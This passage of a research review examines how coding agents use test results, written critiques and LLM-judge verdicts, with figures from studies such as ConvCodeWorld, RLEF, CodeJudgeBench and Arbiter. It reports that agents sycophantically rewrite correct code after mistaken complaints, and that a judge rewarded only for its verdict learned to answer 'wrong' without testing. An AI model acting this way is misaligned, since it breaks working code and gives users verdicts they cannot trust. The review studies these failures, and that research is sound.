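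These checks rule out widespread copying, but not hints that give away part of a solution. Access to the reference solution seems to have mattered more than the ability of the model writing the comments. After one round of expert comments, GPT-4o's score rose from 50.8% to 64.2% when GPT-4o wrote them and to 65.8% when Llama 3.1 70B did, although Llama solved fewer problems on its own.

The novice's feedback allows a fairer comparison between words and execution results, because it mostly restated the results and added a guess. In one example from its prompt, a sorting function fails with an assertion error. The novice copies the error and adds that the list is in descending order instead of ascending. The agent could have worked this out from the two lists in the error.

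Adding the novice's comments to a full set of tests raised GPT-4's score by 2.0 points, DeepSeek-Coder 33B's by 10.5 and CodeLlama-7B's by 7.5. DeepSeek-Coder had gained only 0.6 points when the number of tests rose from three to the full set, so it seems to have needed help interpreting the extra results. The experiment doesn't show that weaker models read prose better than tool output, because the comments included a diagnosis by GPT-4o, a stronger model than either DeepSeek-Coder or CodeLlama. As in the study by Olausson and colleagues, a weaker model may have benefited from a better explanation.

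### Adding tests to expert advice

Qwen1.5-32B solved 75.9% of the problems with expert comments alone. When it also received all the test results, it solved 57.1%, or about 214 fewer problems, even though the results were accurate. CodeLlama-7B lost 6.5 points in the same comparison. The test output therefore changed its revisions for the worse, although its scores with tests alone had suggested that it ignored test output.

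Han and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with several kinds of feedback at once. The result for the larger Qwen1.5-72B supports this, since adding the tests raised its score from 84.4% to 87.2%. But Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than Qwen1.5-32B, also improved, from 80.9% to 83.7%. Ten rounds of test output also take up prompt space, and the experiment limited most models to 8,000 tokens. Running out of room could explain some of the loss, although the researchers didn't test this.

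### Tools and words in 2023

*MINT* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) had earlier measured the gains from tools and from written feedback separately. It tested 20 models on 586 tasks, 136 of them coding problems. The models could run Python code and had two chances to submit an answer. If the first answer was wrong, a simulated user replied only "Your answer is wrong." In a second condition, GPT-4 also wrote suggestions while the models worked.

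Each additional turn with tools raised success by about 1 to 8 points, while GPT-4's suggestions raised it by about 2 to 17 points for every model except GPT-4. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because the first is for a single turn and the second is for a whole session. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 2.7% with one turn to 36.2% with five, and the suggestions then added 15.2 points. Some of the gain from extra turns must come from having a second chance to answer, which a model with one turn doesn't get.

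On the coding problems, GPT-4's suggestions raised GPT-3.5's score from 29.4% to 39.0% and Claude 2's from 36.8% to 47.1%. GPT-4's score fell from 59.6% to 56.6% with its own suggestions, a difference of four problems. Suggestions helped when they came from a model stronger than the agent, which fits the ConvCodeWorld result, though all these models are long obsolete.

### Training on one kind of feedback

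ReflectionCoder is a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained to revise code using full test results and novice comments. Han and colleagues compared the ReflectionCoder and DeepSeek-Coder families on that combination of feedback and on expert comments, which ReflectionCoder's training had not included.

| Model | First attempt | All tests and novice (as in training) | Expert only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2% | 48.2% | 82.8% |
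| ReflectionCoder 6.7B | 37.4% | 50.4% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 41.6% | 56.6% | 85.4% |
| ReflectionCoder 33B | 41.6% | 57.2% | 81.4% |

With expert comments, the trained models scored about 4 points lower than the originals. The researchers conclude that training on one combination can make a model worse at using others. The training also did little to improve how the models used the combination it covered. The smaller ReflectionCoder led by 2.2 points there, but it had the same lead on the first attempt, before any feedback. The larger one gained 0.6 points, or about seven problems.

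Reinforcement learning worked better in *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama 3.1 models on programming-contest problems with up to three attempts each. After a failed attempt, the model received the output of the visible tests. Training rewarded the model if its final program passed all the visible and hidden tests and penalised it if any test failed. The table compares three independent attempts with three successive attempts using feedback, and only one program counts in each case.

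| Model | Three independent attempts | Three attempts with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% | +6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% | +9.8 |

Before training, the models often submitted the same program again even though the feedback pointed out its errors. GPT-4o also did no better with feedback (24.3%) than with independent attempts (25.3%). In another version of the training, the 8B model never saw test output and always made three attempts. It reached 10.9%, compared with 16.0% for the full method. This suggests the model has to practise with real feedback to learn to use it, but the two versions also differed in when the model stopped making attempts.

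The gain only partly carried over to other benchmarks. On HumanEval+, the trained 70B model scored 1.8 points higher with feedback than with independent attempts, the same difference as before training. The 8B model went from losing 1.4 points with feedback to gaining 2.0.

### Replacing true feedback with random feedback

A model could score higher after several attempts without using the feedback, because training may only have taught it to write more varied programs. To test this, Gehring and colleagues replaced the true feedback with output from an unrelated problem. They ran a faulty solution to that problem on its own tests and showed the model the result. The visible tests for the original problem still determined when to stop, so only the content of the feedback was false.

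The trained models repaired far fewer programs when given random feedback, and a smaller share of their final programs passed. The gap between true and random feedback widened with more rounds. The models therefore relied on the content of the test output.

But random feedback only slightly reduced the chance that at least one of ten final programs passed. Gehring and colleagues infer that models given random feedback resort to trying a series of different programs. Apparently, telling a trained model that its program failed is enough to make it try something else, and accurate details about the failure help it choose what to try.

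According to the paper's appendix, the random-feedback test covered only the trained models, so it can't show how much training increased reliance on feedback. The evidence for an increase is indirect and comes from the repeated programs and the small benefit of feedback before training. As in the false-facts arm, part of the drop in performance under random feedback also comes from the false facts themselves.

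### Agents that reason instead of running code

A model trained to reason at length might rely less on execution results, since it can predict what its code will do without running it. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) scored 4,018 software agent runs on how strongly the agent favored its own reasoning over feedback from the environment. Runs with higher scores resolved fewer issues, and reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models.

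Hard issues could make agents both think longer and fail, so this correlation doesn't show that ignoring the environment caused the failures. A second result is somewhat better evidence. The researchers did two runs with low reasoning effort on each issue and kept the one with the lower overthinking score. This resolved 27.3% of the issues, nearly as many as high reasoning effort did, at 43% lower cost. Both runs were on the same issue, so its difficulty can't explain why one scored lower, but some of the benefit could still come from having two runs to choose from.

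ConvCodeWorld suggests the opposite. Han and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. With full test results, the reasoning version improved more on its first attempt than the ordinary model did (26.6 points against 20.1), but with expert comments alone it improved slightly less (35.9 against 37.0). The reasoning version was allowed twice as many tokens, which may account for part of its advantage.

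Both findings could be right. In ConvCodeWorld, test results arrive automatically after each attempt, but a software agent usually has to decide to run the tests. A reasoning model might use test results well when it sees them but not run the tests often enough. Neither study separates running the tests from using the results.

### When a reviewer contradicts passing tests

None of these experiments shows which message an agent follows when a test passes but a reviewer calls the code wrong. Reviewers often reject correct code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three GPT models reviewing other models' implementations rejected correct ones about as often as wrong ones (45% to 61% versus 48% to 63%).

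Such a complaint should have little effect on an agent whose tests have made it 90% sure that the code is right. If the reviewer rejects 55% of wrong programs and 50% of correct ones, a rejection lowers that probability only to 89%. A rejection from a much better reviewer, who rejects 90% of wrong programs and 20% of correct ones, lowers it to 67%. Even then, the code is probably right, so the agent should look for a failing case before it edits anything.

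Current agents often edit code in response to mistaken complaints. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested Gemini models from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon with simulated users who complained without giving a failing case. In one set of coding tasks, four of the models edited files after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints. In one example, the code passed all 153 tests until the agent rewrote it, after which three failed. Most edits did no such damage. The 3.8 Flash model edited files after 80% of the mistaken complaints but broke a working requirement after only 5%, so counting broken programs would miss most of its reliance on the reviewer.

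In a separate review task, agents judged whether a fixed patch met each requirement, read a complaint and judged again. Across five models, they reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement was met. Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the requirement was met. The agents evidently treated the complaint as a reason to doubt all their judgments, though it gave no details to justify this.

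The agents already had evidence for their first judgments, but it mattered a lot whether they used it before or after reading a complaint. Bui had them write down their claims and confidence before reading the complaint and gave them a rule for consulting this record. Reversals in patch review then fell to 1 in 6,130. In a smaller experiment on reports and calculations, mistaken complaints led the agents to spoil 54.7% of the good drafts without a record, 45.3% with a record written after reading the complaint, and 12.0% with one written before. An agent that has already read a complaint seems to discount its earlier checks.

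Simply telling an agent to stand firm also makes it less likely to act on valid complaints. Under such a rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash left unfinished code unchanged in more than half of the cases where users reported real bugs. Bui's experiments don't test detailed but incorrect criticism, which may be harder to resist than a bare "that's wrong". The users are simulated, and all the agents are Gemini models.

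Other agents may behave differently. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations with a user who insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user every time without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. This is weak evidence about how agents respond to test results, because each configuration gave only six replies and the conflict was with documentation.

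Agents can also conclude that a test is wrong. In one case from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a test expected 1 where the specification's example gave 2, and a colleague wanted to release the program that night. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to special-case that input to make the program pass, and proposed correcting the test instead. This is a single case, but the agent clearly compared the execution result with the specification.

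A reviewer sometimes contradicts test results it has seen. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a review in which Qwen-2.5-72B declared that the relevant tests had failed while citing evidence that the official tests had passed. Against its instructions, the model had given more weight to failed commands from the agent's own attempts to test the code. An agent that received only this verdict could not know that its program had passed the official tests.

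Nobody seems to have published an experiment that combines passing and failing tests with approving and disapproving reviewers for the same programs. The least studied combination is a failing test with a reviewer who calls the code good. Whether an agent stops or keeps revising in that case would show whether it relies on the reviewer or the test. Nobody seems to have repeated ConvCodeWorld's nine feedback combinations with current models either, so it is unclear how many current models still need words to use a test result.

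## What happens when the verdict or the test is wrong?

When an evaluator wrongly reports a fault in working code, agents often edit the code, and some of those edits break it. The same evaluator may also catch real faults, which the agents then repair. A round of feedback raises the share of correct programs only if the agents fix more programs than they break.

### The break-even point

Let p be the share of programs that are correct before the round. The evaluator flags a wrong program with probability s, and the agent repairs a flagged wrong program with probability r. The evaluator also flags a correct program with probability f, its false-alarm rate, and a correct program survives the resulting edit with probability k. If the agent edits only what the evaluator flags, the change in accuracy is

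$$\Delta = (1-p)\,s\,r - p\,f\,(1-k)$$

The first term counts the programs that go from wrong to right, and the second counts those that go from right to wrong. An example with invented values is s = 0.8, r = 0.3, f = 0.2 and k = 0.8.

| Correct before the round | Repaired | Spoiled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.2% | 2.8% | +4.4 points |
| 90% | 2.4% | 3.6% | −1.2 points |

The same evaluator helps the weaker agent and hurts the stronger one, because the stronger agent has fewer faults to repair and more working code to lose. The round breaks even at

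$$p^* = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + f\,(1-k)} = \frac{0.24}{0.28} \approx 0.857$$

An evaluator that was good enough for last year's agent may therefore harm a more accurate agent this year. If an agent is already right 95% of the time, the false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 20% to about 6% before the round stopped making its results worse.

Repeating the round doesn't help the stronger agent either. If the four rates stayed the same, both agents' accuracy would move towards 85.7%. The weaker agent would rise from 70% to 74.4% and then 77.6%, while the stronger agent would fall from 90% to 88.8% and then 87.9%. Real rates would change between rounds, since agents fix the easy faults first.

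A false acceptance lowers s in the formula, so the agent misses a repair it could have made, but the score can't drop below where it started. Only a false alarm can make the round harmful. An experiment that uses the true label to decide when to stop sets f to zero, so it can't show this harm.

### How often LLM judges are wrong about code

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2025) tested 26 LLM judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems. One answer in each pair passed the benchmark's tests and the other failed. The judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the correct answer without running any code. Random guessing would score 50%.

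| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Prometheus-14B (trained as a judge) | 59.1% | 62.8% | 49.3% |

The best judge still chose the wrong program 18% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering did far better than the other models, even those trained specifically to judge. Newer models have replaced all of these, so error rates today may be lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 62% on the program pairs labelled hard, but that figure is low partly because the labels depended on how many strong judges got a pair wrong.

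These scores overstate how well a judge performs in a coding agent's loop, where it usually sees one program and has nothing to compare it with. When Jiang and colleagues had ten of the judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, the judges gave the correct and the wrong program the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, scored the wrong one higher in 7%, and tied on the rest. A tie doesn't show whether the judge would have passed both programs or failed both, so s and f can't be calculated from these results.

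Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. The conference version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that variable names and misleading comments swayed them too. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the choice of model, the task format and the prompt all affected such verdicts. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that judges remained biased even when the prompt told them to write test cases before scoring.

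Whether an evaluator errs by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work matters as much as how often it errs. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge feedback comments on 366 faulty programs that high-school students had written, and compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones.

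The judges in that study assessed critiques of code that was always faulty, so the result applies most directly to using a second model to screen a reviewer's critiques before an agent reads them. About 7.5% of the critiques were invalid. A judge that passes 96% of the valid critiques and 75% of the invalid ones would reduce that share only to about 6%, which hardly justifies the extra call.

The GPT reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions* made the opposite error, rejecting about half of the correct implementations they saw. The next table applies the formula to both kinds of evaluator, keeping the invented values r = 0.3 and k = 0.8. The row for the agreeable judge rests on a guess that it would treat programs as it treats comments.

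| Evaluator | Flags wrong code (s) | Flags correct code (f) | Change at p = 70% | Change at p = 90% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 20% | +4.4 | −1.2 | 86% |
| Agreeable judge | 25% | 4% | +1.7 | 0.0 | 90% |
| Reviewer close to guessing | 55% | 50% | −2.1 | −7.4 | 62% |

The lenient judge barely helps a strong agent but hardly harms it. The reviewer that rejects half of the work it sees flags more than twice as many faults, but it noticeably harms both agents.

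### Correct programs that fail the agent's own tests

The remaining unknown is k, the chance that correct code stays correct after being called wrong. In Bui's experiments with mistaken complaints, roughly one in sixteen of Gemini 3.8 Flash's edits did damage, which puts k at about 94%. Those complaints contained no failing case, whereas a faulty test supplies one that looks like proof that the code is wrong.

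Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such tests in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who introduced self-debugging. Four models each wrote a program and ten tests for it, using only the task description. If the program failed any of the ten tests, the model had to fix it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, all since replaced by newer ones.

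On HumanEval, 89.8% of the expected outputs in GPT-4o's tests were correct. But one bad test is enough to fail a good program, and only 59% of GPT-4o's ten-test suites had no wrong expected outputs. Asking for twenty tests per problem lowered that to 48%. The false-alarm rates below follow from the counts that Chen, Tao and colleagues report.

| Model | HumanEval: wrong programs that failed | HumanEval: correct programs that failed | LiveCodeBench: wrong programs that failed | LiveCodeBench: correct programs that failed |
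|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 38% | 96% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 42% | 98% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88% | 50% | 98% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 76% | 56% | 98% | 84% |

On HumanEval, 88% of GPT-4o's first programs were already correct, so more than three-quarters of the test failures were on correct programs. On the harder contest problems of LiveCodeBench, the tests failed almost every program, whether or not it was correct.

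Chen, Tao and colleagues gave the model either only the verdict after a failure or the details (the input, expected output and actual output). They ran both conditions twice, once with the benchmark's true tests and once with the model's own. These are the scores after two rounds on HumanEval+.

| Model | First attempt | True tests, verdict | True tests, details | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details |
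|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 92.7% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% |

With true tests, detailed feedback worked better than the verdict alone for every model, though for Llama the difference was a single problem. With the models' own tests, detailed feedback worked worse than the verdict alone for every model, and both worked worse than keeping the first attempt.

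In Claude's first round, its tests raised false alarms on 62 of its 146 correct programs. Its total of correct programs fell by 1 after a bare verdict and by 13 after details. Claude must have broken more correct programs than that, because it also repaired some wrong ones. If it repaired those as often as it did with true tests, it broke about 5 of the 62 after the verdict and 17 after the details, which would put k, the share that stayed correct, at about 92% and 73%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that a false detail does far more harm than a false verdict.

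### Why the expected output misleads

One HumanEval task asked GPT-4o for a function that returns the largest index at which an element is smaller than the one before it. For [5, 4, 3, 2, 1], its program correctly returned 4, but the test GPT-4o had written expected 1. After seeing the mismatch, the model decided that the function should return the first such index and rewrote the loop to search from the front. The new program passed the faulty test but no longer did what the task asked.

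If the feedback had been only "wrong", the model would have had to reread the task description, which was correct. Instead, the feedback gave the model an incorrect expected value to aim for. Chen, Tao and colleagues call this kind of feedback "post-execution" because it compares the final output with an expected one.

For their alternative, in-execution feedback, they split the program into basic blocks (stretches of code with no branching inside), ran it on a test input and recorded the variables before and after each block. The model saw the input and these values, but not the expected output or whether the test passed, so it had to decide for itself whether the program was correct. In the example, the model worked through the blocks, confirmed that 4 was right and kept the program.

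This removes the expected output, which is the least reliable part of a test. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid, compared with 89.8% of its expected outputs, because choosing a valid input is easier than computing the correct output for it. The result is close to the neutral-facts arm of the six-arm design.

In-execution feedback mainly avoided the damage that the faulty tests did, and its own benefit was small. After two rounds on HumanEval+, GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen each gained 0.6 points over their first attempts and Claude lost 1.8. On LiveCodeBench, all four gained 0.5 to 1.6 points, or two to seven of the 450 problems. The study didn't test asking the models to check their programs again without a trace, so some of the gains may come from the rechecking alone.

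Chen, Tao and colleagues also suggest that post-execution feedback has potential on harder problems, where a program that fails a test is more likely to be wrong. By the formula, a lower p should help. But only GPT-4o improved overall on LiveCodeBench with its own tests, by 3.1 points after a bare verdict. Claude's score didn't change, and Llama's and Qwen's fell. Llama's scores by difficulty suggest why. They fell from 72.3% to 64.8% on easy problems and rose only from 10.3% to 10.9% on medium ones. On harder problems, the model has more wrong programs to repair but can repair few of them, so r shrinks along with p.

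### Separate agents for testing and repair

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Cao and He's *ExecuCritic*, tested the same problem on real software. When one agent writes both the patch and the test, it can build the same misreading of the bug report into both, and the wrong patch then passes the wrong test. *ExecCritic* therefore uses separate agents for the two tasks. A test agent reads the report and the faulty code and writes a test. A control program checks that the test runs and fails on the faulty code, then freezes it. A repair agent writes a patch and may revise it up to five times after reading the test's output. It can't see or change the test, and it is allowed to submit a patch that still fails.

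Requiring a test to fail on the faulty code doesn't ensure that the test is correct. For example, a faulty median function might return 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of 2.5. A test that expects 2, the lower of the two middle values, fails on this function and so qualifies, but it also fails on a correct function. To count valid tests, Tao and colleagues therefore also ran each test on the benchmark's reference solution, but they didn't show the results to either agent.

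Both agents were versions of Qwen3.5-35B. The last two columns show the share of bugs resolved on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three repair runs.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
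| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained test agent lowered the score by 3.9 points, even though every message came from a tool and accurately reported what happened. Linear interpolation between the untrained and trained test agents suggests that tests stop lowering the score when roughly 40% to 45% of them are valid. This estimate is crude because it rests on two data points and counts as invalid the tests that never qualified, even though the agent's first patch was kept in those cases.

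The test agent first learned by imitating 5,000 runs by a stronger model, which raised the share of valid tests from 22.2% to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning then rewarded tests that failed on the faulty code, passed on the reference solution and distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones. This raised the share to 62.2%. The better tests increased an untrained repair agent's resolved rate by 6.8 points, from 3.9 points below its rate without a test to 2.9 points above it.

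Training the repair agent added 7.1 points even without a test, so much of its benefit came from better first patches. Another version, trained to repair without test feedback, did just as well without tests (68.7%) but gained only 1.6 points when it then received the trained agent's tests, compared with 4.3 for the version that had practised with feedback. The two kinds of training were nearly additive. Together they reached 72.6%, 11.4 points above the original agent, though this comparison doesn't account for the extra computation.

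After training with feedback, the repair agent was still misled by bad tests. It lost 3.7 points when the tests came from the untrained agent, almost as much as before training. This may be because training gave it little incentive to go against a test. The training tests were the official ones for tasks from SWE-ReBench, a separate collection, and a patch that failed its test received almost no reward even if it was otherwise correct.

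### Incomplete coverage as false acceptance

A test suite that doesn't check a required behaviour accepts every program whose only fault is in that behaviour. Suppose a task requires three behaviours and the test checks only one. If each wrong patch gets exactly one behaviour wrong, and all three are equally likely to be the faulty one, the test accepts two-thirds of the wrong patches, even though the test itself contains no errors.

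Test suites written by people have this weakness too. On MBPP, 91.5% of GPT-4o's first programs passed the original tests, but only 76.5% passed an extended set with 35 times as many tests. If the added tests are right, the original tests accepted about 64% of the wrong programs. The same calculation gives 35% for HumanEval.

Limited coverage may restrict how much even valid tests help in repair work. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, generated tests raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%, about half of the gain from the benchmark's own tests. On SWE-bench Pro, they raised it from 61.6% to 62.3%, 6% of the available gain. Tao and colleagues point out that a typical Pro task has three tests that a correct patch must newly pass, versus one on Verified, while each generated test targets a single behaviour. They also say that the benchmarks differ in other ways, so coverage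 is only a plausible explanation.

A second agent that writes tests independently can catch an omission that the first would have repeated in its own tests. In a bug from the Django web framework, the initial patch checked an argument's type only if the argument was non-empty, so it skipped the check for an empty list. The independently written test used an empty list and failed, and the agent corrected the condition. Two agents can still misread a bug report in the same way, particularly when they share a base model. If a test contradicts the specification, an agent can also pass it with an incorrect program, and the result is counted as a success.

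### Finding the mistake afterwards

A wrong test and a wrong verdict both send the agent in the wrong direction, but they leave different evidence behind.

| | Bare verdict | Critique | Failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking it | Judge the program again from scratch | Compare the claim with the code | Work out the expected value from the specification |
| Repeating it | The answer may change with order or naming | The same | The same result, unless the test depends on chance or timing |
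| Tracing it | Nothing to trace | To a claim, if it is specific | To one input and one expected value |

A faulty test is much easier to expose than a faulty verdict because anyone can compare the test's expected answer with the task. Whether the answer for [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] should be 1, for example, can be checked by reading the task and counting. An agent may still fail to expose the faulty test, as GPT-4o's rewrite shows.

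Repeating a test or asking more judges helps less than one might expect. A wrong test gives the same wrong result each time it runs, so a frozen one can repeat its false alarm through all five revisions. Asking several judges helps only if most of them are right about the kind of case in question. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most of the judges accepted most of them. Letting any four judges veto a comment raised that to 30.9%, and this rule still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments.

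## Does an evaluator that runs the code give better feedback?

An evaluator that runs a program can support its verdict with an input that makes the program fail. How much that evidence helps depends on what the agent does next.

A verdict or a score is enough for selection, in which an agent writes several complete programs and submits the one that the evaluator rates highest. An agent that instead revises a single program also needs to know what caused the result, so that it can decide what to change.

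Suppose an evaluator scores three programs 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, and only the first is correct. Choosing the highest-scoring program gives the correct one. But an agent that revises until its program scores above 0.5 would stop at any of the three, including the two incorrect ones. An evaluator can therefore rank programs well enough for selection even when its scores are useless for deciding whether to keep revising.

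### How Arbiter tests a program

Deng and colleagues trained Arbiter, a judge that runs code, for both uses. It can make up to 30 tool calls to test a contest program, but it is never given the official tests or a reference solution. It returns a verdict, a written diagnosis and a counterexample generator, which is a short Python program that prints the input suspected of making the contest program fail. A few lines of Python can produce a huge input.

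In one case, Arbiter found a fault in a program that had passed every official test. The task was to build an array whose sections had given minimums and maximums. The program stored 0 to mean "no minimum given", although 0 was also a legal minimum. Arbiter generated a one-element array whose minimum had to be 0, and the program wrongly answered that no such array existed.

During training, a separate judge ran each generator, checked that the input it produced was legal and compared the program's behaviour with a reference solution. When the program was faulty, most of Arbiter's reward came from this check.

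| Result on a faulty program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Arbiter calls the program wrong | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The program fails on the input | 0.75 |
| Arbiter names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Accepting a correct program earned 1.00. The diagnosis earned nothing for being correct, since the judge had no automatic way to check it.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding only the verdict. The reward rose during training, but verdict accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per run fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of runs with none rose from 45% to above 70%. This approach probably failed because 85% of the training programs were faulty, so a model could earn 85% of the possible reward by always answering "wrong". Under the full scheme, the same guess earns about 0.04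 per program.

The full scheme errs in the other direction, by encouraging Arbiter to accept programs that are probably faulty. If Arbiter can't find a counterexample, the reward for rejecting the program is at most about a fifth of the reward for correctly accepting it. Accepting then has the higher expected reward even when the program has only about a 20% chance of being correct. Deng and colleagues tested an extra penalty for false acceptances. On hard problems, their figures imply that it lowered the share of faulty programs accepted from 11% to 7%, but also the share of correct programs accepted from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

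### What running the code changed

To test Arbiter, Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge, a set of 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. Five language models and five human programmers wrote the programs, a third of which are correct. The table covers the 630 programs for the harder problems. The false-acceptance figures are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

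| Evaluator | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Faulty programs broken by a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, reading only | 25% | 14% | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, running code | 61% | 21% | 46% |
| Arbiter (the same model after training) | 67% | 7% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5, reading only | 80% | 4% | 92% |

Running code made the untrained Qwen model much less likely to reject correct programs, but it also accepted more faulty ones. A plausible reason is that it accepted programs as correct when its own tests found no errors. On UOJ-Bench, a set of 1,525 faulty programs, Qwen recognised 87% as faulty when it only read the code, but 69% when it could run it. Some of that drop may come from runs that ended without a verdict.

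Without running any code, GPT-5.5 gave better verdicts than Arbiter, so an evaluator doesn't have to run code to be accurate. However, Deng and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5's output cost 29 cents per review, compared with less than half a cent for Arbiter's.

The untrained model wrote about 70,000 tokens per hard program when it could run code and 11,000 when it couldn't, so part of its improvement may come from working longer. Length alone probably doesn't explain Arbiter's results, because a single Arbiter review found more counterexamples than eight reviews by the reading-only model, although Arbiter had also been trained.

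### Revising with a diagnosis or a counterexample

In the revision experiment, two models each started from eight programs per problem and revised them up to eight times. After each attempt, the model received its old program and one kind of feedback. The official judge's feedback was a single line with the verdict, the number of the failed test and a score out of 100. The table gives the best score from up to eight submissions, averaged over nine medium and twelve hard problems.

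| Feedback | GPT-OSS-120B, medium | GPT-OSS-120B, hard | Qwen3.6-35B, medium | Qwen3.6-35B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 62.8 | 12.8 | 52.4 | 9.5 |
| Previous code only | 81.6 | 28.5 | 59.8 | 16.6 |
| Official verdict and score | 86.0 | 35.5 | 64.7 | 17.4 |
| Arbiter's verdict and generator | 84.1 | 35.8 | 65.9 | 13.4 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 89.2 | 39.1 | 69.0 | 20.1 |
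| All three parts of Arbiter's feedback | 88.6 | 38.3 | 67.7 | 19.3 |

On the hard problems, GPT-OSS-120B gained 26.3 points with Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis. Rewriting its program without feedback and keeping the best of eight submissions accounted for 15.7 of those points. The official judge's feedback added 7.0, and the diagnosis added the remaining 3.6.

The 3.6-point difference is an average over twelve problems, so a gain of about 43 points on one problem could account for it. The direction of the difference is more convincing than its size, because Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis beat the official judge's feedback by 1.1 to 4.3 points for both models at all three difficulty levels, including the easy problems not in the table. They did so even though Arbiter wrongly accepted about 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's faulty programs during these revisions, while the official verdict was always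 right.

The diagnosis also did better than the generator in ten of the twelve comparisons (two models, three difficulty levels, and one or eight submissions). Missing generators don't explain this, because the reported rates imply that about nine in ten of Arbiter's rejections included a generator.

The more likely explanation is that the generator was hard to use. The model received the generator's source code but couldn't run it. To benefit, the model had to work out what input the generator would print, what its own program would do with that input and what the right answer was. The feedback included neither the expected output nor the actual one, so it gave the model less information than an ordinary failing test would.

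The diagnosis had already provided much of that help. Arbiter is instructed to explain the fault and why the input triggers it, so its diagnosis can also describe the counterexample. Three competitive programmers checked 400 diagnoses and judged 83% of them correct. Of the 163 that correctly identified a real fault, 82% pointed to specific code and 54% also gave the correct behaviour. In one, Arbiter explained that a program updated a stored value before looking up the old one and recommended reversing the two steps, which is close to telling the model the fix.

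These results don't show that words are better than execution results in general, because both the diagnosis and the generator came from an evaluator that had run tests. Two useful comparisons are missing: an ordinary failing test with the input and both outputs, and a diagnosis that the same evaluator writes without running any code.

### Limited submissions and unlimited reviews

Deng and colleagues limited the number of submissions to the official judge but did not match the amount of compute across conditions. An Arbiter review of a hard program in USACO-Judge takes about 47,000 output tokens on average, while the official judge's feedback requires no model. The experiment had no arm that used the same amount of compute to sample new programs, so it can't show whether the reviews helped more than extra attempts would have.

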